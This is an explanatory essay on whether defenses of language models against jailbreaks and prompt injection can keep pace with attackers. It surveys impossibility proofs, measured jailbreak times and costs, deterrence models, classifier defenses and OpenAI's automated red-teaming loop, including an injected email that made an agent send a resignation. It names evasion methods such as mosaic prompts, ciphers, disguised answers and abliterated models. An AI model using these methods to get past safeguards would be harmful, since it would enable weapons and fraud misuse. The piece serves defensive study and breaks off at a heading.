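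The proof assumes that the model will apply any code the user describes. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models in 2023 often made mistakes at such tasks, but they thought a model that could run programs might manage it. A model could also refuse. The filter in the proof checks only the output, whereas a real one can also check the conversation, where the user may have explained the code. Glukhov and colleagues reply that predicting the effect of such instructions can amount to predicting what an arbitrary program will do. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can do this for every program. They concede that the theorem doesn't technically apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but the task is often difficult in practice.

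They allow an exception for a system restricted to an approved list of replies, though this restriction makes it much less useful. The choice of reply can still encode other information, but only a little at a time. With 1,000 approved replies, each reply conveys at most about 10 bits. That is enough to name a murderer, but a user would need about 800 replies to extract a page of 1,000 characters at eight bits each.

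A user can also get forbidden content without the model ever outputting it, by asking for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembling them. This works only if the user knows, or can find out, how the pieces fit together. Glukhov and colleagues call this method a mosaic prompt and conclude that developers should treat the problem as a matter of computer security, with access controls and user monitoring, rather than expect a better classifier to solve it.

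In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study prompt filters that run much faster than the model they protect. Developers want such filters because checking every prompt with a second large model takes a lot of computation. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve.

In one such puzzle, the solver squares a number t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two primes. If t is 10 and n is 77, a solver who starts with 2 ends with 16. The maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, which gives her a shortcut. She divides 2^10 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keeps the remainder, 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16. With huge primes and billions of squarings, the solver might need hours while the maker needs a moment. Extra computers don't help the solver, because each squaring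 starts from the result of the one before.

The attacker in the proof encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key. He then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model extracts them, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that doesn't have time to solve the puzzle can't tell this prompt from an ordinary one. If time-lock puzzles exist, as most cryptographers believe, then some models can't be protected by any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model itself.

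But the theorem shows only that such models exist. The one in the proof is specially built to find and solve hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues concede that its behavior may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, for example, attackers stole over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network through a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical. Such cases are a good reason to take the result seriously, but they aren't evidence that any particular chatbot solves hidden puzzles.

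A milder version of the same gap is more plausible, since a large model may understand an obscure dialect or a simple cipher that a small filter can't read. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) lists rare dialects and words drawn with keyboard symbols among the ways to get past guardrails. A filter as capable as the model would close this gap, but Ball and colleagues point out that the developer would then have to make sure the filter itself is trustworthy. The theorem also doesn't apply to a filter that can inspect the model's internal workings, where the decrypted request would have to appear at some point.

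Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about output filters, which covers even filters with more computing power than the model. In the proof, the output contains a puzzle that would take any realistic filter too long to solve, and the output is defined as harmful because of what the solution would reveal. An ordinary user couldn't solve the puzzle either and would gain nothing from it, so the theorem is less relevant to jailbreaks than it sounds. It fits better where harm comes from consequences that nobody can foresee, such as those of a complicated business plan. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, but their theorems support only the weaker claim that no method of building such filters works for every possible model.

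Vassilev, who works at the US standards institute NIST, makes the broadest claim, that every fixed set of guardrails lets some harmful prompts through, even if prompts have a maximum length. His proof adapts an argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. A program could search for a proof that some prompt can't be produced by any program shorter than a million bits, and print the first such prompt it finds. This program can itself be much shorter than a million bits, since writing down the number one million takes only 20. If it found a proof, it would print a prompt that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. So no such proof can exist, even though some prompts do require a program of at least a million bits.

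This is a sound way to show that some truths are unprovable, but the unprovable truth here is about the length of programs that print a prompt. A guardrail has to decide whether the prompt breaks a policy, a different and possibly much easier question. If the policy is to block every prompt that contains the word "murderer", a simple program can enforce it perfectly. A guardrail that blocks everything is useless, but no harmful prompt gets past it, and Vassilev's proof doesn't require a guardrail to be useful. The proof therefore doesn't establish his conclusion about jailbreaks.

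His conclusion may still be right for useful guardrails, for a simpler reason that he also discusses. A historian, a cryptographer or a thief could ask how people break the encryption that banks use. If all three type the same words, a filter that sees only those words has to treat them alike, so it will either refuse the historian and the cryptographer or help the thief.

### An attack that exists may be impossible to find

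Even if every useful defense of a language model has a weakness, the arms race could still end if attackers can't find it. Good encryption is secure for this reason, since the right key would unlock it but attackers can't find the key. Vassilev acknowledges that his proof doesn't show attackers how to write a harmful prompt. Goodfellow and colleagues hoped that, as classifiers improved, finding inputs that reliably fool them might become impractical, especially for an attacker who can't see inside the model.

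A theorem about every fixed defense would also not settle what happens when the defender keeps changing the defense, as in Majumdar and Chavan's model. The attacker then has to keep finding new vulnerabilities, and whether he can keep up depends on how long each one takes to find.

For present language models, the search for a successful attack is short. Nasr and colleagues needed a median of 13 queries against an undefended model. Some narrow defenses have done much better, such as the program that checked responses for a known secret, although Glukhov and colleagues' argument implies that some encoding of the secret would have got past the program if the model had produced it.

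Even that program's perfect record against 15,000 attacks shows only that those attacks failed. A cryptographer can at least link the difficulty of breaking a scheme to a problem that mathematicians have studied for decades. Nobody has found a comparable link for a general-purpose language model, so its developers can't predict how much effort the next attack will take, even if they know how much the best one so far took.

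## Can attacks be made too costly to be worth trying?

A defender who can't make an attack impossible may still be able to make it unprofitable. Good encryption is an extreme example, because trying every key would cost far more than any secret is worth.

### How fast the defender has to be

Majumdar and Chavan use a Stackelberg game to work out how good a defense has to be to deter an attacker. The defender commits to a level of testing and repair. The attacker sees that level and decides how much effort to spend looking for a weakness. If the defender finds the weakness first, she fixes it and the attacker gets nothing. If the attacker finds it first, he exploits it until she repairs it.

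He finds the weakness at a rate of ra per day, where a is his effort and r is the productivity of each unit of effort. She finds it at a rate of m per day. Once he has broken in, she repairs the weakness at a rate of μ per day, which takes 1/μ days on average. He therefore wins the race with probability ra/(ra + m). The exploit is worth v to him for each day that it works, and each unit of effort costs him c whether or not he wins. His expected profit is

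(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca

Each extra unit of effort adds less to his chance of winning than the one before, so if the first bit of effort doesn't pay, no amount will. For a very small effort, his chance of winning is about ra/m, which makes his expected gain vra/(mμ). This is no more than his cost, ca, if

mμ ≥ vr/c

So the defender deters him if the product of her discovery and repair rates reaches vr/c.

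Suppose an exploit is worth $1,000 a day, and each unit of effort costs the attacker $50 and adds 0.01 to his daily rate of discovery. To make the attack unprofitable, the product of the defender's discovery rate (m) and repair rate (μ) must be at least 1,000 × 0.01 / 50 = 0.2. If she needs ten days on average to find the weakness (m = 0.1) and two days to repair it after a break-in (μ = 0.5), the product is only 0.05, a quarter of what she needs. The attacker makes the most profit with ten units of effort, which let him find weaknesses as fast as she does. He then has a 50% chance of finding this one first, so he spends $500 for an expected gain of $1,000.

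If each unit of effort cost the attacker $200, the threshold would fall to 0.05. The defender already meets that threshold, so the attacker wouldn't search at all. At the original price, the defender could deter him by finding weaknesses four times as fast, repairing them four times as fast, or doing both twice as fast.

If the defender falls short of the threshold, the attacker's chance of breaking in is 1 − √(mμc/(vr)), which falls steadily as she improves, but his effort may not fall. At a discovery rate of 0.05, he puts in 9.1 units of effort and succeeds 65% of the time. If she doubles her rate to 0.1, he works slightly harder but succeeds only half the time. If she judged her investment by the amount of hostile activity, she would think it had backfired.

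Fast repair matters so much here because the attacker earns money for as long as the exploit works. Repairing faster after the break doesn't help against a jailbreaker who wants only one answer. If the answer is worth V to him, the same reasoning shows that the defender has to find the weakness at a rate of at least Vr/c to deter him.

### When deterrence costs more than it saves

Majumdar and Chavan also show that a defender who could deter an attack may do better to put up with some risk. In the example, suppose a break-in costs her $1,000 a day, as much as it earns the attacker. It lasts two days on average and happens half the time, so her expected loss is $1,000. To deter him by testing alone, she has to raise her discovery rate from 0.1 to 0.4. If each increase of 0.1 costs $300, her main choices are these:

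| Discovery rate | Spending | Chance of a break-in | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no change) | $0 | 50% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.28 | $533 | 17% | $333 | $867 |
| 0.4 (deterrence) | $900 | 0% | $0 | $900 |

Deterring the attacker completely costs the defender less than doing nothing, but stopping at 0.28 costs even less, because the last bit of testing costs more than the loss it prevents. If the price of each increase fell to $250 or less, she would do best to deter him completely. If it rose above $500, she shouldn't buy any more testing.

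In general, if L is the defender's loss per day, deterrence by testing alone is worth buying when raising the discovery rate by one unit costs no more than Lc/(2vr). L includes only the losses that the defender herself bears. If a company bears only $200 of the $1,000 that its users lose each day, the highest price at which it would pay for deterrence falls from $250 to $50. This could easily happen with prompt injection, where the developer pays for the defense but attackers steal the user's mail.

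The defender can also buy faster repairs. Suppose she already pays for both testing and repair without deterring the attacker. If repair gets cheaper, her best choice is to buy more repair and less testing, so break-ins become shorter but remain just as frequent.

All these amounts are invented, and Majumdar and Chavan describe the numbers in their experiments as illustrative. Nobody seems to have measured v, r and c for a real group of attackers, but testers have measured how long it takes them to break particular models.

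### How long a jailbreak takes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading AI companies' safeguards by trying to break them. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of forbidden requests, so an attacker doesn't have to start again with each question. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart, both tested with requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. Breaking the second took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

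This is a fortyfold increase, but it applies to one of the most heavily defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team, describes a single model that took about five hours to break on biology and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. The time needed to break the latest models also varied between companies, from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Davies calls time a rough measure, and his team still broke every model it tried.

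In 2026, the institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. This test was about hacking and the earlier one, which took seven hours, was about biology, so the two figures don't show that safeguards got worse.

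Researchers have also begun to measure the cost of attacking a model in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports estimates by FAR.AI, a research organization, of how much an attacker would have to spend to make each of four leading models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing.

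These differences seem to come from deliberate work, which is encouraging for deterrence. The UK AI Security Institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing them. Smarter models were not much harder to trick in a public contest that the institute ran with the company Gray Swan AI, where a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. A company can therefore choose to make its models harder to attack, although some have evidently chosen not to put much effort into this.

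### What it costs to raise the price

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for one such effort, which Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They wrote a "constitution" describing which kinds of content to allow and block, then used a language model to generate many training examples from it. They trained two classifiers on these examples, one to check the user's prompt and the other to check the model's answer as the model writes it. If the policy changes, the developers can revise the constitution and generate new examples.

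Human testers spent over 3,700 hours attacking this defense and found only one fully successful jailbreak. But the defense added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of ordinary requests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) say in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these drawbacks limited its use.

In further tests, attackers got past the same design by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces or having the model disguise its answer. The Anthropic team therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. This was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run. To save money, the team then used a small classifier to check everything and a larger one to check only what the small one flagged.

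In the final version, a simple calculation on the model's own internal activity replaces the small classifier. The model already does most of the necessary computation while writing its answer, so this step adds almost none. Based on the result, the system sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier and combines the two scores.

The testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. In the table, a break is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

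| System | Computing cost | Serious breaks | Queries tried | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version uses about a thirtieth as much compute as the system in the first row. If that system added 23% to the compute needed to run the model, as the original did, the final version adds about 0.8%. It refuses one request in 2,000. Some of those refusals are presumably correct, so the false refusal rate is lower.

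Cunningham and colleagues have shown convincingly that the defense got cheaper, and they have probably shown that it also got harder to break. Testers made 198,000 queries over about 1,736 hours, and the only serious break took 30 hours to find. But at the first system's rate of serious breaks, that many queries would produce 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions, but the same calculation gives a 32% chance of that happening by luck. The comparison is also imperfect because the systems protected different models, and the questions and prizes changed.

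Even successful jailbreaks can make the model less accurate, which the table doesn't show. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks that disguise its answers. It normally got 74% right, but only 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may therefore get a much less competent assistant, which lowers v in the deterrence formula. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that he could look for one that does less damage, and the institute's testers say that the answers they extract are nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's.

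Experts outside Anthropic's prize program have since found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes a fully automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for both Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that checks prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.

### What real attackers do

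Many attacks that would work never happen, because an attacker often has to pay before he knows which victims will be profitable. Suppose it costs $5 to write an injection for one particular person's assistant, and the injection works on one person in a hundred and brings in $200 when it does. The attacker takes in an average of $2 for every $5 he spends, so he would lose money by attacking everyone. The 10,000 people in every million whose assistants are vulnerable are safe as long as he can't tell who they are. If the cost falls to $1 per person, attacking the whole million becomes profitable. A long period without attacks is therefore weak evidence that a system will stay safe when attacks get cheaper.

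*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compares academic attacks on machine learning with what companies see. The group, which included researchers at Meta and two security firms, found that real attackers mostly guess or use simple tricks, and that many never deal with the machine-learning model at all. For example, one security firm's phishing-page detector made mistakes, but there was no evidence that attackers had caused them with adversarial examples. In 2020, the consulting firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use adversarial examples, stolen models or tampered training data. In 2022, companies still treated these threats as a low priority.

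In a public discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, the head of AI at the security firm Sophos wrote that calculating an adversarial example is less expensive than building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious common mark on them. Since many ordinary attacks already get past detectors, he saw no reason to give adversarial examples priority.

By that reasoning, attackers avoid difficult attacks partly because easier ones exist. If defenders stopped the easy attacks, the difficult ones might become worth the trouble.

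Searching for an attack can also be less productive against real systems than in the laboratory. Academic papers often assume that an attacker can send a classifier as many inputs as he likes and see each decision. But a spammer on Facebook faces several systems at once and may not learn whether any of them acted on his post, when, or why. This lowers r, so the defender can deter him with less effort.

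Chatbots remove much of this protection. A jailbreaker sees the chatbot's answer at once and can attack in plain English, so a jailbreak is now one of the simple things an attacker can try. Participants in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues beat every defense with injections they wrote by hand. Apruzzese and colleagues were writing about filters for spam, malware and phishing, so their evidence is a poor guide to how many people will attack a chatbot or an agent.

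Their economic point still applies, though, and companies have begun to use it in judging jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft rating system from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. It scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four questions:

- how much the attacker gains compared with other available tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
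- how easy it is to use
- how easy it is to discover

The first score limits how much the others can matter. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic may score zero, since criminals already sell that service. A jailbreak could also lose points over time without anyone fixing it, because it is always compared with the tools currently available.

### When one break serves many attackers

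The simple deterrence calculation assumes that one attacker pays for his own search and keeps what he finds to himself. But a jailbreak is text, so he can sell it or post it online. If ten criminals would each earn $1,000 a day from the exploit in the earlier example, and the finder can collect its full value to all of them, v rises to $10,000. Deterring him would then require a unit of effort to cost $2,000, up from $200.

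Reuse also makes the reported costs of jailbreaks hard to interpret, because the cost of running an attack leaves out the work of developing it. Running the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack cost about $330 against Constitutional Classifiers and $210 against the GPT-5 classifier. Those sums alone would deter almost nobody, but the institute notes that its researchers needed months to develop the method. A researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help.

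If developing the attack cost $100,000, an invented figure, an attacker working alone would pay $100,330, while a thousand attackers sharing the method would pay $430 each. The institute withheld the attack text and some details, which keeps the cost for other attackers closer to that of working alone.

The attack also took about 660,000 queries in one case and 800,000 in the other. The institute ran them on accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. The companies would probably have banned an ordinary customer long before the attack finished, so the real cost could be much higher than the computing bill.

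### Does automation favor the attacker?

Automated search makes each unit of effort cheaper or more productive, and either change raises the threshold vr/c. The institute's red team already relies on automated search. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team sending thousands of automated prompts to a model that had refused a dangerous request, until the model complied.

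If automation let the attacker in the earlier example search ten times as cheaply, the threshold would rise from 0.2 to 2. If it also made the defender's testing ten times faster, her product would rise from 0.05 to 0.5. That is still a quarter of the threshold, so his chance of breaking in would stay at 50%. If it made her repairs ten times faster too, her product would reach 5 and she would deter him. In this model, automation helps the defender more than the attacker if it speeds up repairs as well as the search for weaknesses. That may be hard to achieve for language models, because their repairs are so uncertain.

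OpenAI offers some evidence that automation is helping defenders. The company used intensive automated red teaming to improve the safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol, then changed how it trains the model itself. In OpenAI's own tests with cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This may be a smaller obstacle to an attacker than it sounds. If each attempt succeeded independently at these rates, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to get past Astra's refusals, up from between two and three. That would hardly deter someone typing each attempt by hand, let alone someone using a program, although the refusals are only one layer of the company's defenses.

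### What happens when both sides spend more

It isn't obvious whether more spending on both sides helps the attacker or the defender. Consider a system with ten weaknesses. Each side has the same chance, q, of finding each one, and the two searches are independent. The attacker can use any weakness that he finds and the defender misses, so each weakness is usable with probability q(1 − q).

When both sides spend very little and q is 1%, the attacker has only a 9.5% chance of having at least one usable weakness. That chance rises to 61% when q is 10% and 94% when q is 50%, then falls to 61% when q is 90% and 9.5% when q is 99%. Extra spending mostly helps the attacker at first, because he finds weaknesses that nobody was looking for, but later it mostly helps the defender, because she has found nearly everything that he could find.

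So even if breaks become more common as AI makes searching easier, the trend may not continue. But a defender will reach the safer end only if her repairs last and new models don't keep adding weaknesses. Otherwise, both sides may stay near the middle, where the attacker does best. If both sides use the same automated tools, they will tend to find the same weaknesses, which helps a defender who runs the tools before releasing the model.

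The measurements don't show where current models are on this curve. Some jailbreaks that used to take minutes now take hours, which is consistent with defenders catching up. But Davies reports that whenever defenders improved, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks. He expects attacks to keep getting more complex where dedicated people are trying, and he thinks the problem is far from solved.

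A defender has to pay to check all her traffic, while an attacker pays only for his own attempts. For a service that spends $10 million a month on running its model, a defense that adds 23% to the bill costs $2.3 million a month, and one that adds 0.8% costs about $80,000. Both are far more than the few hundred dollars that some of these attacks cost to run. The defense can still be worth buying, since one check protects against many attackers and all the customers share the bill. But making a defense cheaper can help deter attacks even if the defense gets no stronger, because more companies will be willing to use it.

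### Attackers who don't want money, or who go elsewhere

Some attackers don't care about profit. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon may value one good answer so highly that no realistic expense would deter him. He may still lack the skill or time to find a jailbreak, but a defense that works by making attacks unprofitable is much less reliable against him than against a thief.

He can also turn to less protected models. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that Tech against Terrorism, a London organization, tested 134 leading language models with 627 requests that someone planning an attack might make. The organization judged that 81 models gave a complete answer and another 51 gave useful advice, so only two passed.

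The rates for individual requests were much lower. Users who said they were terrorists got a usable response in just under 2% of cases. The figure was 16.9% for users who said they were safety researchers, which a terrorist could easily claim to be.

The testers also tried 13 "abliterated" models, which are copies altered to remove their safeguards. All 13 failed. An attacker can run such a copy on his own computer, where the developer can't monitor him or repair the model. Making a well-guarded model harder to jailbreak might therefore stop attacks on that model without preventing any harm, because attackers could switch to an altered copy, just as image spammers went back to sending text.

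Making a model harder to jailbreak still matters if it can do something that the alternatives can't. The UK AI Security Institute cites estimates that openly available models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. It adds that the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so sooner or later somebody will offer that ability without safeguards. Strong defenses on the leading models can delay this, and the institute calls the delay an "adaptation buffer". If those estimates are right, the buffer for any particular ability may give governments and companies less than a year to prepare for attackers who no longer need a jailbreak.

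## Can the defender learn and respond faster than the attacker?

A defender who can't prevent or deter every attack can still try to be quicker than the attacker, by slowing his learning or speeding up her own. An attacker learns from feedback, meaning anything he can observe about how an attempt turned out. In one test by Jain and colleagues, attackers who got no feedback never won.

An attacker may need very little feedback. Suppose he wants a classifier to mistake his photo of a cat for a toaster, and the classifier returns only a label. He can start with a photo of a real toaster and make it look more and more like the cat, checking after each step that the answer is still "toaster". Each answer shows him which side of the classifier's boundary the picture is on. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) tested two attacks of this kind on CIFAR-10 pictures.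 One, HSJA, uses the answers to estimate which way the boundary runs. It started at an average distance of 20 from the picture it had to imitate and got to 3.4 after 1,000 queries, 1.4 after 2,000 and 0.4 after 5,000.

### Secret designs and secrets that can change

The defender could hide how her defense works, but the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 against relying on a secret design. He wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns its design, and that its users should be able to change the key whenever they like. If a secret design leaks, the defender has to invent another, which takes longer than changing a key.

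Tsingenopoulos and colleagues apply the same rule to AI systems. Their attacker had no information about whether the classifier had an extra defense, but it still learned to get past one using only the classifier's labels.

Hiding a design slows some attackers down, as the attacks on MELON showed, but the defender permanently loses this benefit once somebody publishes the design. A secret the defender can change is better, provided the attack can't succeed without it. Data Sentinel can use a new secret word every time, but this hardly helped it against Nasr and colleagues.

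### Limits and bans

Limiting the number of attempts works best against attacks that need many. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers took about 660,000 queries. One account sending 100 messages a day would need 18 years to send that many, though 1,000 such accounts could do it in a week. Other attacks need so few attempts (a median of 13 against one undefended model) that no company could limit its customers to fewer.

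Bans force attackers to buy more accounts, which can be expensive. Suppose an account costs $20 and the company bans it after 50 suspicious queries (both figures are invented). The institute's attack would then use up 13,200 accounts, which would cost $264,000, compared with about $330 for computing. The attack would cost much less if accounts were free or the company were slow to notice. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that attackers can open many accounts, hide their internet addresses and work together, and that some systems don't require an account at all. Bans help even less against prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim.

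### Spotting an attacker by his questions

The defender can also look for attacks in the queries, since an attacker who improves an input step by step sends many similar ones. An earlier defense called Blacklight rejects images that are too similar to previous ones. But an attack called OARS uses these rejections as feedback to learn how to vary its queries.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues therefore built a detector that answers every query. It compares each image with the last one it flagged as hostile, and if the two are close enough, it returns the classifier's second choice of label. The attacker can't tell whether the answer is true. The researchers tested this detector against HSJA and against BAGS, which makes partly random changes and keeps the ones that help. In some tests, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the attack's settings, the detector's threshold for "close enough",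 or both. The table shows how often each attack reached a distance of 3 or less within 5,000 queries.

| Attack | Detector | BAGS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 5% | 100% |
| Learning | None | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed | Fixed | 0% | 7% |
| Learning | Fixed | 93% | 85% |
| Fixed | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Trained, then frozen | 30% | 2% |
| Learning | Learning (best run for the attacker) | 5% | 23% |

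The fixed detector worked very well until the attacks began to learn. The learning detector did much better, even though the attacks in the last two rows could also transform their images to make the queries look less alike. It barely affected honest users, lowering accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most about 0.3 percentage points.

The defender does have to keep learning, though. On MNIST digits, attacks that trained against a frozen detector succeeded up to 39% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the HSJA version of OARS succeeded 50% of the time against a detector that had not been trained against OARS, and retraining the detector cut that to 5%. Success rates leveled off after several rounds of attack and retraining, which Tsingenopoulos and colleagues take as a sign of an equilibrium for each dataset and attack.

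The honest traffic in these tests consisted of unrelated pictures, so it was easy to tell apart from an attack. An honest user who submits frames from a security camera would send thousands of nearly identical images and might look just like an attacker. The tests also included only one attack at a time. Detecting attacks on language models would be even harder, because a jailbreaker can put the same request in completely different words.

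### Why random defenses need a limit

Randomness in the defense makes the attacker's feedback less reliable. If an input works once and fails the next time, he has to repeat the test to learn whether his latest change mattered. The random choice is also a good secret in Kerckhoffs's sense, since the defender changes it with every message.

But if she doesn't limit his attempts, randomness only delays him. With the best mixture of the two filters in the earlier example, each attempt gets through with probability 0.433. If the attempts are independent, five in a row fail with probability 0.567^5, or about 6%, so at least one of five attempts succeeds about 94% of the time. To keep his overall chance below one half, she could allow him only one attempt, or 68 if each had a 1% chance of getting through.

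### Lying to the attacker

Returning a false label is a form of deception. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out what the defender of a language model could gain from deception in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*. In their game, a jailbreaker wants a particular kind of forbidden content and disguises the request, for example as a poem or in technical jargon. The defender has a limited amount of effort, c, to divide among all the combinations of content and disguise. One unit of effort on a combination blocks it every time, and half a unit blocks it half the time. In the main version of the game, guarding against one disguise does nothing to stop the others.

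For example, suppose there are ten disguises and the defender has five units of effort. Attackers want seven kinds of content. The most popular accounts for 30% of attacks, the next for 20%, and the other five for 10% each. An attacker will always use the least guarded disguise, so the defender has to guard all ten equally. Her best option is to put all five units into the most popular content, at half a unit per disguise. This blocks half of the attacks seeking that content, or 15% of all attacks, and the other 85% succeed.

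In general, if n is the number of disguises and p is the share of attacks aimed at the most popular content, the attackers' success rate is 1 − cp/n. Combining disguises in pairs raises n from 10 to 45 and the success rate to 97%.

Now suppose she pretends to be weak against one disguise by accepting requests that use it but returning harmless, useless answers. The attackers conclude that this disguise works best and all switch to it, so she needs only one unit of effort for each kind of content, however many disguises exist. Five units then block the five most popular kinds, which make up 80% of attacks, so only 20% succeed.

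This depends on the attackers believing her. Wu and colleagues call the outcome an equilibrium, but it isn't one in the usual sense, because an attacker would gain by changing his strategy. The other nine disguises are now unguarded, so anyone who sees through the trick succeeds every time. In this example, deception still beats the honest defense if more than about 19% of attackers fall for it. That's a small share, but attackers can warn each other, and some can check what they receive. For example, a criminal who asked for a program can run it and see that it doesn't work.

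Wu and colleagues forced the attack to use the best-defended disguises, and its scores fell by 35% to 71%, depending on the target model, the dataset and the measure. Because the choice was forced, the experiments don't show how many attackers would be fooled.

They also didn't measure the effect on honest users, which could be the strongest reason not to use deception. Suppose one request in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags one honest request in 2,000. In a million requests, it would catch 90 hostile ones and flag about 500 honest ones. If the system refuses to answer, honest users at least know that something went wrong and can rephrase, but if it deceives them, they get a useless answer that looks real. Wu and colleagues suggest that attackers might take such an answer for a hallucination, a confident mistake of the kind language models already make.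 Honest users would probably think the same and trust the product less.

### Learning from one example

A defender can also shorten the time between an attack's first success and the fix. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how much a defender could learn from a single successful jailbreak. In their approach, a language model writes many variants of the jailbreak, aimed at other forbidden requests. The defender then uses these variants, along with some ordinary requests, to train the filter that checks users' prompts.

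They tested this on three models with six jailbreaking strategies. After seeing one example of each strategy, their best method cut the success rate more than 240-fold for new attacks that used the same strategies and more than 15-fold for attacks that used altered versions of them. Averaged over both kinds of attack, the success rate was 12% when the filter trained only on the original examples and about 1.3% with 1,000 variants of each.

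This is good evidence that one repair can cover a whole family of attacks. The filter's refusal rate on ordinary requests also barely rose. Peng and colleagues note that this may be partly because they trained the filter on requests from the same collection they used for the test.

Blocking more inputs can hurt users when the attacker is a stranger who plants text in documents. Zorz describes a test in which the PromptGuard detector stopped one attack but threw away whole documents that the agent needed, so the agent finished only 16% of its users' tasks.

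The altered attacks in the 2024 study were also fixed in advance, so nobody could study the updated filter and write new attacks against it. Peng and colleagues say that attackers who know the method may be able to evade it. Later attackers have got past stronger filters, including Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input filter.

Even a company that can fix every jailbreak would have to do so extremely fast. Suppose an attacker needs seven hours to find each new jailbreak, about as long as the UK AI Security Institute's expert took with one model, and the company fixes each one a day after the attacker first uses it. The attacker then has a working jailbreak for 24 out of every 31 hours, or 77% of the time. To reduce this to 10%, the company would have to detect and fix each jailbreak within about 47 minutes. It would have more time if each fix made the next jailbreak take longer to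 find, but less if the attacker started looking for the next one while the last still worked.

### OpenAI's loop for Atlas

The company can gain time by finding the attack first. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how it tries to do this for the agent in its Atlas browser, which reads web pages and clicks and types on the user's behalf. The process is a loop:

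1. An attacking language model proposes an injection to hide in, say, an email.
2. A simulator works out how the agent would respond and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats this several times before settling on a final version. Reinforcement learning makes it better at finding injections that work.
4. OpenAI retrains the agent, concentrating on attacks that currently succeed, and uses the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards.

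In one simulated attack, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent read a planted email and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI retrained the agent on attacks found this way and gave the new version to all Atlas users. OpenAI says the attacking model found strategies that hadn't appeared in its human testing or in outside reports, and that some attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps.

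OpenAI claims an "asymmetric advantage" over outsiders because its attacking model has access to the agent's reasoning, which the company doesn't show to users. This is plausible because an outsider whose injection fails knows only that it failed, while the reasoning can show whether the agent overlooked the injection, misunderstood it or recognized the trick. The advantage would also remain if the loop's design were published, consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle.

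But the company has this advantage over each outsider separately, and there may be thousands of them trying different things. The loop also can't fix weaknesses that the attacking model doesn't find, and other automated attackers have tended to repeat a few tricks. OpenAI itself compares prompt injection to online scams and says it is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". It hopes to keep making attacks harder and lowering the actual risk, so even if the loop works, it will deter attackers and keep losses tolerable, but attacks will still be possible.

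### Has the loop worked?

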